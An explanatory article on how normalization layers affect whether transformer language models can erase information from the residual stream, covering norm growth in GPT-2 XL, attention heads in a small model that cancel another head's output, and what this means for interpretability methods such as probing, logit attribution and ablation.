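# Normalization layers and whether transformers can erase information once written

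## The residual stream, normalization layers and five meanings of "erase"

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. For each piece of text in its input, it keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream, and it computes its output by adding further vectors to it in many steps. Before each step, the network copies the vector and rescales the copy to a standard size, which is called normalization. The step takes the rescaled copy as input and adds its result to the original vector, which normalization leaves unchanged.

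A transformer has no delete operation. A later step can remove what an earlier one wrote only by adding its exact negative. Otherwise the old content remains, though it may be so small relative to newer content that it has little effect. The difference matters to researchers who read the internal vectors to learn what a model is computing, and to developers who want to remove private or dangerous knowledge from a model and confirm that it is gone. Researchers use "erase" for several outcomes, and some findings that seem to conflict are about different ones.

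### Blocks that read and add

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each, called the token's embedding. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It then passes through a stack of layers, each made up of an attention block followed by an MLP, or feed-forward, block. The attention block has several heads that work in parallel. Each head gathers information from the vectors of the current and earlier tokens and adds it to the current token's vector. The MLP block handles one token at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes its neurons as pattern detectors. Each neuron compares the token's vector with a stored pattern and adds a stored output vector, scaled by how well the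 two match. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

Most current models use a design known as pre-norm. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, write it for a single token as a rule that repeats at every block. With x(l) for the stream that reaches block l, the rule is

x(l+1) = x(l) + F(Norm(x(l)))

Here F stands for whatever the block computes, attention or MLP, with its own learned weights. Its output is the block's update, u(l). Applying the rule from the first block to the last gives

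x(L) = x(0) + u(0) + u(1) + … + u(L−1)

so the final stream is the embedding plus the sum of all updates, each with the same weight. (Some recent designs replace the plain sum with learned mixtures of earlier outputs.) The update u(3) remains a term in this sum however many blocks follow. Whether the total still shows any trace of it is another matter, just as 5 + 3 − 3 contains a 3 and yet equals 5.

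*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, gives the same sum but leaves normalization out of the notation, because for any fixed input normalization mostly multiplies by one number. This simplification is fair for many purposes, but it omits something important for questions about erasing, because that number determines how strongly an old update affects a later block.

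### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Two forms of normalization are in common use. For a vector v with d entries,

LayerNorm(v) = γ · (v − μ) / σ + β

RMSNorm(v) = g · v / RMS(v), where RMS(v) = √((v₁² + … + v_d²) / d)

In the first formula, μ is the mean of the entries and σ is their standard deviation. The model learns γ, β and g in training, with a separate value of each for every entry. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed the second form, which is now the usual choice, on the hypothesis that LayerNorm helps because it rescales and that subtracting the mean adds little. The second form performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model.

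Suppose v = (9, 3, 3, 1), with γ and g set to 1 and β to 0. The squares of the entries average 25, so RMS(v) is 5 and RMSNorm returns (1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2). LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, 4, which leaves (5, −1, −1, −3). The squares of these entries average 9, so σ is 3 and LayerNorm returns roughly (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1).

Doubling the vector to (18, 6, 6, 2) doubles its RMS to 10, so dividing by the RMS gives (1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2) again. LayerNorm's output is also unchanged, because each entry's difference from the mean doubles and so does the standard deviation. Zhang and Sennrich state the general rule as RMS(αx) = αRMS(x), so any positive α cancels when the scaled vector is divided by its RMS.

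A block's output therefore depends only on the direction of the residual stream vector, not on its length. The same is true of the model's final prediction, because a pre-norm transformer normalizes the stream once more after the last layer. The effect of an old update thus depends on its size relative to the whole stream. If the rest of the stream grows tenfold and the update stays the same, the update contributes about a tenth as much to a later block's normalized input.

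The original transformer used post-norm, which normalizes the residual stream itself after each addition: x(l+1) = Norm(x(l) + F(x(l))). Each block therefore rescales everything that earlier blocks wrote, so the stream is no longer the plain sum above.

Pre-norm replaced post-norm largely because it is easier to train. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proved that at the start of training, post-norm produces large gradients (the signals used to adjust the weights) near the output, so developers have to start with very small adjustments. Pre-norm avoids this. Its drawback, according to *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026), is that the stream can grow without bound.

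### Features and the shortage of dimensions

A common working assumption is that the updates carry features, which are directions in the residual stream that correspond to properties of the input. As an invented example, suppose that a model has a "plural noun" feature, a vector p of length one. The stream then has a large component along p at the word "keys" but not at "key". A block reads the feature by taking the dot product of its input with p. Barez and colleagues treat this picture as a useful approximation with known counterexamples, and the same caution applies to the plural noun example in what follows.

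A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Models seem to represent more features than that by using nearly perpendicular directions, which causes some interference whenever a block reads one of them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream's dimensions are in heavy demand. One MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier blocks contain about 100 neurons per dimension. These communicate through the stream with as many neurons in the later blocks, and attention heads write to the same space. The paper notes that whatever a block adds persists "unless another layer actively deletes it".

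This led Elhage and colleagues to conjecture that some neurons and heads may do "memory management", clearing dimensions for reuse by reading what another block wrote and writing its negative. They suggested this tentatively, based on two observations. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they subtract the pattern they detect. Some attention heads mostly attend to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in the matrix that turns what they read into what they write, so they write some directions back with the sign reversed. They added that these neurons and heads might delete information only under certain conditions, in which case they would be doing ordinary computation more than clearing space.

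Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, later examined the neurons of 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. They computed the cosine similarity between each neuron's input and output weights, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. In every model, the median was positive in the early layers, where neurons tend to strengthen what they detect, and negative at the end, where they tend to reduce it. This fits the conjecture but doesn't establish it, because the measurement covers only the weights. In these models, a second set of input weights, the gate, can flip the sign of a neuron's output, so a neuron whose weights suggest subtraction sometimes adds. Gerstner and Schütze also suggest that the late neurons sharpen the prediction, which is a different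 purpose from freeing space.

### Five meanings of "erase"

After the text "The keys to the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Suppose an early block adds 3p to the stream at "keys", and the stream there then has length 5.

In *cancellation*, a later block adds −3p and the component along p returns to zero. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) defines erasure as one part of the model writing content, other parts reading it, and another part reading the same content and writing its negative. Exact removal is awkward because the part that writes the negative must match the content's original size but reads it only after rescaling. The model can keep the information even after exact removal. An attention head may already have copied it to the stream at "cabinet", or another block may have recorded it at "keys" along a second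 direction, q. In either case, the model still produces "are" although the update is gone from the sum.

*Dilution* leaves the update unchanged. Later blocks add large vectors at right angles to p until the stream has length 50. The component along p is still 3, but its share of the length falls from 0.6 to 0.06, so it is ten times smaller in the normalized copy. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the team behind the Kimi models uses the same word for the shrinking share of each layer. A later block whose weights along p are ten times larger would read the feature at its former strength, so a diluted feature can remain readable and in use. Only rounding in limited-precision arithmetic would eventually destroy it.

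*Linear erasure* means that, across many inputs, no linear predictor (one that uses a weighted sum of the stream's entries) can recover a property better than a constant guess. Suppose later blocks leave plural nouns with +3p in half of all contexts and −3p in the other half, singular nouns have no component along p, and nothing else in the stream distinguishes the two. Both groups then average zero along p, so a linear predictor scored by squared or logarithmic error can do no better than always predicting the overall frequency of plurals. The choice of score matters, because a simple cutoff at 1 would still pick out half of the plurals. A predictor that squares the component along p gets every noun right, and later MLP blocks can do the equivalent with two neurons, one that responds to +p and one that responds to −p.

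*Disuse* leaves the stream unchanged. Suppose the heads that fetch the subject's number are in layers 10 to 12. From layer 13 on, 3p is still there at full strength, but no later computation depends on it. Barez and colleagues call this "leftover" information from earlier processing.

The strictest meaning is *information loss*, where different inputs give the same internal state, so no method could tell them apart. "Key" and "keys" begin with different embeddings, so by the unrolled sum, their streams become identical only if the updates in the two runs differ by exactly the opposite of that initial difference, in every dimension. Cancelling only the component along p is not enough. Information loss implies linear erasure and disuse of the lost property, but neither of them implies information loss. Normalization causes a small loss of this kind. A stream and its double yield the same normalized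 copy, so the stream's length is missing from the block's input, though it is still present in the stream.

All five terms describe activations, the values a model computes while it runs. Even if a model removes 3p from its residual stream on every run, its weights can still contain everything needed to write 3p on the next one.

### What the instruments detect

The simplest measurement is the norm, the length of a vector. A growing norm is a condition for dilution, but it does not identify which updates have lost their share. A falling norm is more informative because it implies some cancellation. The squared length of x + u is |x|² + |u|² + 2x·u, which is smaller than |x|² only if x·u is negative, meaning that the new update u points partly against the existing stream x. Comparing particular updates by cosine similarity can help identify what was removed. A value near −1 between an early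 update and a late one makes cancellation plausible if their lengths also match. A late update that points exactly the other way but is a tenth as long removes only a tenth of the early one. A value near −1 also does not establish that the late block was responding to the early one.

A probe tests whether a property can be recovered from a model's internal states. To test for grammatical number, for example, a researcher collects the states at many nouns, labels them singular or plural, trains a small predictor on some of them and tests it on the rest. A linear probe computes w·x + b, with w and b learned from the labelled examples. If it fails, the property may have been linearly erased or there may have been too little training data, and a more flexible probe may still succeed. But a flexible probe may also work out the answer from unrelated clues. Barez and colleagues recommend a control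 in which the same probe is trained on random labels, so that only accuracy beyond that baseline counts. Even then, a successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe found.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses a piece of information. The researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" but replaces one internal value, such as the stream at "keys" after layer 5, with zero or with the value from a run on "The key to the cabinet". The rest of the computation proceeds normally. If the model's preference for "are" over "is" drops, the output depended on that value. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the information, since another copy of it may have produced the same output.

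The table shows these measurements for the examples above. For the last column, the researcher replaces the whole stream at "keys", at the depth in question, with the stream from the singular run.

| State of the stream at "keys" | Component along p | Linear probe for number | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation, with a second copy along q | 0 | succeeds | yes, if later blocks read q |
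| Dilution | 3, in a stream of length 50 | succeeds, given precise enough data | smaller, unless later weights compensate |
| Linear erasure | +3 or −3, averaging 0 | fails | yes, if later neurons respond to both signs |
| Disuse | 3 | succeeds | none |
| Information loss | same as for "key" | fails | none |

Failed probes cannot establish the last row, however many there are, because the next one might succeed. Showing information loss requires two different inputs that produce the same state, and ruling it out requires either a proof that no such pair exists or a procedure that recovers the input from the state.

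## Growing norms in GPT-2 XL and the argument that deletion is hard

In 2023 the interpretability researchers Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner found that the norm of GPT-2 XL's residual stream grows by about 4.5 percent at each layer. They argued that normalization makes it hard for a later block to cancel an earlier update, so the model learns to write larger updates that overshadow the old ones. Later measurements confirm that the norm grows in many models. The explanation was a guess, as Heimersheim and Turner said themselves, and some of its steps are better supported than others.

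### The measurements

GPT-2 XL, the largest of the GPT-2 models OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. Heimersheim and Turner had GPT-4 write dozens of texts resembling GPT-2's training data, added a few of their own, and ran them through the model. They recorded the norm of the residual stream at every layer for each token except the first, where the norm follows a different curve. From layer 5 to layer 41, the norm grew by a nearly constant factor, averaging 1.045 per layer.

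They found long stretches of exponential growth in most of the other open models they tried, including models from the OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. In the smallest models, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 Small, the norm grew faster than exponentially. In some models from EleutherAI, a group that trains open models for research, the norm fell at some layers, which surprised them.

Exponential growth is puzzling because normalization resets the scale of the input before every block. A block in layer 40 receives an input of the same size as a block in layer 10, yet it writes a larger update. Heimersheim and Turner suggested that later layers might have larger weights, or that some property of the normalized input, such as the number of features present, might change with depth. Two inputs with the same norm can activate different numbers of neurons, and the one that activates more can produce a larger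 output.

If the weights are responsible, later layers should produce longer outputs even when every layer receives the same kind of input. For attention, Heimersheim and Turner computed the Frobenius norm of the matrix that each of a layer's 25 heads applies to what it reads. This norm measures how much a matrix lengthens random inputs on average. The norms rose with depth at about the same rate as the lengths of the real attention outputs, but on random vectors the heads' summed output was about five times as long as the real one. Possible reasons are that the calculation ignores which tokens the heads attend to and that random vectors may be a poor substitute for real streams.

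Heimersheim and Turner gave every layer's MLP block random inputs of the standard size. From layer 30 to layer 43 the outputs grew at the observed rate, which again suggests that the weights cause the growth. But the outputs were much too long, because random inputs activated about four times as many neurons as real streams did. None of the norms of the individual MLP weight matrices rose at the expected rate. The fraction of active neurons did rise exponentially between layer 5 and about layer 20, even on random inputs. Most of the evidence favors larger weights in later layers, but they could not work out how the MLP weights produce the growth.

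### What 4.5 percent per layer does to an old update

At 4.5% growth per layer, the residual stream becomes about 4.9 times as long between layers 5 and 41 (1.045³⁶ ≈ 4.9). An update written at layer 5 keeps its length, so its share of the stream's length falls to about a fifth of what it was, halving roughly every 16 layers.

How large an update must be to cause this growth depends on its direction. Let a be the length of a layer's update as a fraction of the stream's length, and c the cosine similarity between the two. The stream then grows by a factor of

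√(1 + 2ac + a²)

To multiply the stream's norm by 1.045, an update that points along the stream (cosine c = 1) must be 4.5 percent as long as the stream. An update at right angles (c = 0) must be √(1.045² − 1), or about 30 percent, as long. With c = 0.3, about 13 percent is enough. Heimersheim and Turner found that the block outputs were far too short to produce the growth at right angles, so they must point partly along the stream.

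This weakens the link between growth and dilution. The part of an update that points along the stream scales everything already there by the same factor, which normalization then removes. If every update were 4.5 percent of the stream and pointed along it, the norm would still grow 4.9 times, but the normalized input to later blocks would not change. With c = 0.3 at every layer, the direction that the stream had at layer 5 would keep about 78 percent of its share at layer 41, compared with 20 percent if every update were at right angles. The one-fifth figure is correct for the original update alone, but later blocks may have written more of the same content.

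### The argument from hidden size

Heimersheim and Turner's explanation for the growth has four steps:

1. A block receives only the normalized copy of the stream.
2. To cancel an earlier update, the block must write its negative at the size that the update has in the stream itself.
3. Normalization removes that size from the block's input.
4. It is therefore easier for a model to drown out an old feature with larger new updates than to cancel it.

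Suppose f, g and h are perpendicular vectors of length one, and the stream at some token is 3f + 4g, which has length 5. For simplicity, let normalization divide by the length, which differs from RMSNorm only by a constant factor. The block then receives 0.6f + 0.8g. It has learned to respond to this input by writing −3f, which removes the feature f from the stream and leaves 4g.

At another token the stream is 6f + 8g, with length 10. The block again receives 0.6f + 0.8g, so it again writes −3f, but this time 3f remains. If the stream were 1.5f + 2g, the same output would overshoot and leave −1.5f. All three streams lie on one ray, a line running out from the origin in a single direction, and a block receives the same input for every point on a ray. For a stream s times as large as the first, the block leaves 3(s − 1)f, which is zero only when s = 1. A block can therefore cancel f exactly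 at only one scale along each ray.

If the block instead adds 12h to the first stream, the length becomes √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13, and the share of f falls from 0.60 to 3/13, or 0.23. The block's output does not have to depend on how much f there was.

However, the effect of this larger update also depends on the stream's norm, which normalization hides from the layer. Added to 6f + 8g, the same 12h lowers the share of f only to 0.38. An update of −3f, though too small to remove f, would have lowered it to 0.35 with a vector a quarter as long. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) makes the general point that a layer can match the stream's norm only on average across tokens, so any update is too weak where the stream is unusually long and too strong where it is unusually short.

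Dilution doesn't have to be exact. A cancelling update that is too large writes the feature back with its sign reversed, while adding more h than necessary only makes f fainter. But dilution also weakens the other features in the stream. In the first stream, adding 12h cuts the share of g from 0.80 to 0.31, whereas cancelling f leaves g as the whole stream. A model that relied on dilution would have to keep rewriting anything it still needed. Heimersheim suggested that a few parts of the model might do this, amplifying information used by much later layers.

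### Ways to recover the size

The third step of the argument fails if the stream contains a component of known size. If every stream also includes 2k, where k is another perpendicular direction, the two streams become 3f + 4g + 2k and 6f + 8g + 2k, which no longer lie on the same ray. After normalization, the component along f is 1.5 times the component along k in the first stream and 3 times in the second. Multiplying these ratios by the known size, 2, gives 3 and 6, which are the amounts to subtract.

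To use this, a block would have to divide one component by another, which an MLP block can do approximately over a limited range. GPT-2's attention blocks add a learned bias, the same vector for every token, that could in principle serve as the reference. But Heimersheim and Turner found that in GPT-2 XL this bias was mostly negligible compared with the rest of the attention output until the final layers. Nobody in this line of work has shown that a block measures the scale this way.

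A block needs no reference if the stream's norm is nearly the same every time, because its weights can be set for the typical norm. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) measured how much the norm varies at a given layer in seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The standard deviation was between 2.3 and 3.6 percent of the mean. By the formula above, a block tuned to the average norm would typically leave about 3 percent of the feature, which is close enough to deletion for most purposes.

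Guda's test was easy, though. The 40 prompts were short questions with one-word answers, many of them rewordings of one another, and Guda measured only the last token of each. Norms could vary much more across the different words and positions in ordinary text.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, by Baroni, Schaeffer, Heimersheim and colleagues (2025), gives evidence from ordinary text. They replaced LayerNorm's division by each token's own standard deviation with division by a fixed average, so that a block's input reflects the true size of the stream. Making this change everywhere at once ruined the model, so a single constant was a poor substitute for the real norms, at least when the unusually long first-token vectors are included. They then removed the normalizations one at a time, training the model a little after each removal. After 800 training steps, GPT-2 XL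 had a loss (prediction error) of 2.505 on held-out web text, compared with 2.480 for a copy that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm.

So GPT-2 XL can work almost as well when its blocks have access to the stream's size. This does not show that the original norms were predictable, because the extra training included a penalty for norms that differed between tokens. It also does not test the proposed reason for the growth, because the weights had already formed under normalization, and a few hundred steps may be too few for a model to replace dilution with cancellation. A better test would compare norm growth in models trained with and without normalization from the start.

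The falling norms in some EleutherAI models are more direct evidence against the claim that cancellation is too hard, because a falling norm implies some cancellation. Heimersheim and Turner acknowledged this and suggested that these models might have learned to predict the scale well enough to delete some content. A reader of their study pointed out that the norms fell in the last two layers, and suspected that this was related to how these models turn the final stream into a prediction. If so, the falling norms are weak evidence about the middle layers, where a model would benefit most from cleared space.

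### Growth from plain addition

A stream can also grow without any difficulty in deleting. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, consider a stream made of L updates, each of length one and each pointing in an independent random direction. Its squared length is

|u(1) + … + u(L)|² = |u(1)|² + … + |u(L)|² + 2 × (the sum of u(i)·u(j) over all pairs)

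The squared lengths add up to L. Each dot product averages zero, because two independent random directions are as likely to point against each other as with each other. The average squared length of the sum is therefore L, and its typical length is √L. In 1,600 dimensions, individual sums stay close to this length, since the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 0.025. Franke and colleagues conclude that a layer would need an update of length about √L to overwrite the whole stream.

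Figliolia and Millidge count the embedding as one more vector of length one, which gives a norm of √(1 + l) after l layers. They point out that the stream's norm must grow unless updates systematically point against the stream. They also describe the opposite extreme early in training, when updates point roughly the same way as the embedding and the norm grows in proportion to depth. The table compares both patterns with GPT-2 XL.

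| Pattern | Total growth, layers 5 to 41 | Growth from layer 5 to 6 | Growth from layer 40 to 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal updates, independent directions | 2.6 times | 8.0% | 1.2% |
| Equal updates, all in the same direction | 7.0 times | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, at its average rate | 4.9 times | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Simple addition could therefore account for much of the total growth, but it does not explain the steady rate. If all updates had the same length, the growth rate would fall in both patterns as the stream got longer. In GPT-2 XL, the rate stays at about 4.5 percent because later blocks write larger updates.

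The difference matters for erasing. If the updates are independent and equal in length, the oldest and the newest are each 1/√42, or about 15 percent, as long as the stream at layer 41, so all are diluted equally. If instead each layer's update is at right angles to the stream and 30 percent of its length, the newest update is 29 percent as long as the resulting stream, and one written 36 layers earlier is 6 percent as long. New content overshadows old content only in this second case, as Heimersheim and Turner's explanation requires.

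Real updates are not independent. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, ran 10,000 text passages through sixteen models, including Qwen3.5, OLMo-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how similar each model's stream was across layers. They summarized the result as an effective depth, which is 1 if all layers have the same representation and equals the number of layers if the representations are unrelated. Independent updates of equal size would give a value just under 2 in a model of any depth, because each stream contains all the updates before it. Fifteen of the sixteen models scored 20 to 44 percent lower. Correlations between updates largely explained the gap, while differences in update size did not. The square-root rule is therefore useful mainly as a baseline.

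*Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) offers a competing explanation for why later updates are larger. It argues that deep layers must produce very large outputs just to keep their influence on a residual stream whose norm is already large. On this account, old content fades only as a side effect, and the model gains nothing from it. Heimersheim and Turner's measurements fit both explanations, since both predict larger weights in later layers.

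Gahtan and colleagues cite measurements on two newer models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, in which the second half of the layers contributes far less than the first. Figliolia and Millidge trained standard models of 18 to 40 layers and found that the sum of the angles by which each layer turned the stream grew more slowly than the number of layers. In such models, the stream's large norm dilutes new updates as well as old ones, so the steady norm growth in GPT-2 XL may be a poor guide to how they treat old information.

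### Weight decay and the normalization gains

Most developers train language models with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Large weights survive only if they improve the predictions enough to offset the shrinkage. OPT and GPT-Neo, whose norms also grew, had a weight decay of 0.1, and Pythia had 0.01. Heimersheim and Turner could not find the value for GPT-2. At first they took exponentially growing weights as a sign that the growth must be useful, since weight decay would otherwise have shrunk them.

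Heimersheim and Turner later qualified their argument because developers often exempt the normalization gains (the learned multipliers γ and g) from weight decay. Raising the gains enlarges a block's input and, in most cases, its output. In GPT-2 XL, each normalization has 1,600 gains, while the first MLP matrix in each layer has about 10 million weights. A model with exempt gains can therefore write larger updates with almost no weight-decay penalty, which makes the growth much weaker evidence that larger updates are useful. The software they used also multiplies the gains into the neighbouring weights before analysis, so some or all of the growth they saw in the attention weights may have been growth in the gains.

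Evidence from newer models points to the normalization gains as the source of growing norms. Franke and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens and found larger norms at deeper layers. They judged the gains to be the likely source because weight decay restrained the other weights. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, examined 16 pretrained models from nine families and found that the gains increase with depth, most clearly in the normalization before the MLP block. In Llama 2 7B, about 99 percent of the gains follow nearly the same upward curve, so later blocks receive their whole input at a larger scale. Figliolia and Millidge argue that weight decay keeps the outputs of late layers in pre-norm models from matching the growing residual stream. Their argument assumes that larger outputs require larger weights, so it is much weaker where the gains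 can grow freely.

Srivastava and Kanan interpret the growth as a signal that marks each layer's position in the network. Their modified design lowered the loss while raising the residual stream's variance, at 1.3 billion parameters, to four times that of a standard pre-norm model. This suggests that a large norm does no harm if blocks can adjust how strongly they read from and write to the stream. The result does not show whether the models benefit from losing old content.

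In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) took a partly trained model with 51 million parameters and continued its training with and without weight decay. The typical size of the stream's entries kept rising without weight decay, but fell by 11 percent with weight decay at a constant learning rate. Weight decay therefore affects the scale of the stream. But they measured this at the token that receives the most attention, which behaves unlike the others, and they followed the change over training time, so the result does not explain growth from one layer to the next.

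### Neurons that work by dilution

There is good evidence that models use dilution in at least the last MLP block. Confidence neurons in this block have large output weights but shift the scores of all possible next tokens by about the same amount, which has no effect on the prediction. They act through the final normalization instead. When such a neuron lengthens the stream, normalization divides everything else by a larger number, so the differences between the tokens' scores shrink and the model becomes less confident.

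Baroni and colleagues tested three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium by replacing each one's activation with its average. This increased the prediction error in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm, as expected if the neurons work only by changing the scale. The version without LayerNorm was also overconfident, although the neurons' loss of effect may not be the only reason.

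These neurons scale down the rest of the stream without reading or matching any particular update, much like the 12h in the example. But they erase nothing, and all the differences between scores shrink by the same factor, so the tokens keep the same ranking.

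## A four-layer model in which attention heads remove another head's output

GELU-4L is a small language model that Neel Nanda trained for interpretability work. Janiak and colleagues found that one attention head in its first layer writes a vector to the residual stream, and that six heads two layers later remove about 90% of it. Because the model uses LayerNorm, the six heads do this without direct access to the vector's true size, which is the difficulty that Heimersheim and Turner pointed to.

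GELU-4L has four layers, each with eight attention heads, and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Its design follows GPT-2, and Nanda trained it on 22 billion tokens, about four fifths web text and one fifth Python code. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so L0H2, the head that writes the vector, is the third head of the first layer. The heads that remove the vector are in layer 2, the third layer.

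### The projection ratio

To track how much of an update b is still in the stream a, Janiak and colleagues use the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = a·b / |b|²

Suppose the stream a is (0, 0, 10) and a head adds b = (3, 4, 0), so |b|² is 25. Before the head writes, a·b and the ratio a·b/|b|² are both 0. Afterwards the stream is (3, 4, 10), a·b is 9 + 16 = 25, and the ratio is 1. If a later head adds (−3, −3, 2), the stream becomes (0, 1, 12), a·b falls to 4, and the ratio falls to 0.16.

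A researcher can also compute the ratio for a single head's output. For the later head it is −21/25, or −0.84, which equals the change from 1 to 0.16. Because the ratios add up, the researcher can calculate how much each head contributed to the removal.

Dilution leaves the ratio unchanged. If a later block adds (0, 0, 100), the stream becomes about ten times as long, but a·b stays the same. A falling ratio is therefore a sign of cancellation, whereas the cosine similarity between the stream and b would fall with either dilution or cancellation. The ratio measures only the stream's component along b, so the same information could survive elsewhere in the stream. An unrelated block can also lower the ratio by chance, but the effect is usually small. In 512 dimensions, the ratio for a random vector as long as b typically has a magnitude of about 0.04.

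### Six heads that oppose L0H2

Janiak and colleagues ran 300 random samples of the training text through the model and computed the ratio between the stream at each depth and the output of every head and MLP block. For L0H2, the ratio was near 0 before the head wrote, rose to near 1 just afterwards, and stayed there through layer 1. It then dropped to a median of 0.12 after the attention block of layer 2.

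Six of the eight heads in that block had consistently negative ratios. Their combined ratio had a median of −0.907, so at a typical token they removed about 91 percent of what L0H2 had written. The middle half of the values ran from −1.128 to −0.700, so the six heads removed less than 70 percent in a quarter of cases and overshot by more than 12 percent in another quarter.

We would expect this spread if the heads cannot measure the size of their target and have to rely on its typical value. The spread is weak evidence for that explanation, because the study did not test whether the errors vary with the length of the stream. The heads also attend to different tokens each time, which would itself vary their output.

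To check whether the six heads respond to L0H2 or oppose it for some other reason, Janiak and colleagues used a narrow form of activation patching. An attention head uses the stream in three ways: queries and keys determine which tokens it attends to, and values supply the content that it copies from them. The test changes only the values:

1. Run the model on a text and store L0H2's output at every token.
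2. Run it again, and subtract the stored output from the copy of the stream from which the layer-2 heads compute their values.
3. Keep the queries and keys as they were, so the heads attend to the same tokens as before.
4. Leave the stream itself alone, so that L0H2's output is still there to be removed.
5. Compute the projection ratio after the layer-2 attention block.

In the patched run, the ratio was 0.91 instead of 0.12, and the median for the individual heads moved close to zero. Janiak and colleagues estimate that about 85 percent of the removal in layer 2 depends on this path. The heads write the negative of L0H2's output because they read that output, as the memory management conjecture of Elhage and colleagues requires. The ratio in the patched run fell again after layer 2, which suggests later blocks can also remove some of what is left.

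L0H2's output may be unusually easy for the six heads to remove. A head takes its values from all the tokens it attends to, so the negative it writes at one token comes partly from L0H2's output at others. This works well only if L0H2 writes similar vectors at many tokens, and a further test, described below, suggests that its output depends little on the words in the text. A feature that changes from word to word would be harder to cancel. Removing a vector that hardly varies also removes little information about the text.

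Janiak and colleagues did not establish why the model removes L0H2's output. Their definition of erasure requires that some parts of the model use the output before it is removed, but they did not identify any. They also did not examine whether later blocks write new content in the cleared direction. They stress that they studied one head in one small model, and they chose L0H2 because it gave the most interesting results of the components they scanned. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also reports cancellation between adjacent layers of large models.

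### How cancellation misleads direct logit attribution

A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, which is the dot product of the normalized final stream with that token's unembedding vector. The difference between two logits determines how much more likely one token is than the other.

The final stream is a sum, so researchers can also divide this difference among the components that wrote the sum. The method is called direct logit attribution. Leaving out LayerNorm's mean subtraction and learned gains, it assigns to a component with output c the amount

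c·w / σ

where w is the difference between the two unembedding vectors and σ is the scale by which the final normalization divided the stream.

The method treats everything a component writes as if it lasted to the end of the model. Suppose an early head adds 2 to the difference between "bottom" and "top", and later heads read its output and subtract 1.8. Attribution gives +2 to the early head and −1.8 to the later ones. The total of 0.2 is correct, but a researcher who looks only at the early head would mistake it for an important cause of the prediction.

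This happens with L0H2. Janiak and colleagues took 30 samples of training text and, at every position, the model's two most likely next tokens. To isolate the part of the six heads' output that depends on L0H2, they subtracted the heads' output in a patched run from their output in a normal run. This part's attribution had a correlation of −0.70 with L0H2's, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.61, so on average the six heads cancel about 61 percent of L0H2's apparent contribution. Perfect cancellation would give −1 for both. The 61 percent is not directly comparable with the 91 percent above, because it covers only the directions that separate two likely tokens and excludes removal that does not depend on reading L0H2.

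Janiak and colleagues also built prompts meant to produce misleading attributions. They chose four tokens whose unembedding vectors align with L0H2's output and wrote a prompt for each in which that token is the natural next word. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top", and the method attributes a substantial share of this difference to L0H2. They then replaced the input to L0H2 with its input from 300 unrelated texts. The head's attribution stayed the same, although its input no longer contained any information about the cupboard. When they did the same to the heads with the highest attribution on the four prompts, those heads' attributions changed drastically.

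So L0H2 does not derive the prediction "bottom" from the prompt. This test alone does not show that its contribution is illusory, since a head could add the same real bonus to "bottom" in every context. It is the removal in layer 2 that suggests little of the bonus reaches the output. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing attributions on prompts with different correct answers, where a constant bonus averages out, and checking them with activation patching.

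### Ablation changes the scale of everything else

Ablation is a more direct way to learn what a component contributes. Researchers remove the component and run the rest of the model, replacing the component's output with zero, with its average, or with its output on an unrelated text (resampling). In a model with normalization, each of these replacements can change more than that component's contribution. If a head's output points partly along the residual stream, removing it makes the stream shorter, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and scales up everything that remains.

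Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived the size of this effect. Let D be the head's attribution for the correct next token, and let S and S′ be the scale of the final normalization before and after the ablation. If the head's output is set to zero and no other component reacts, the token's logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × (old logit) − (S/S′) × D

They measure logits relative to the average over the vocabulary.

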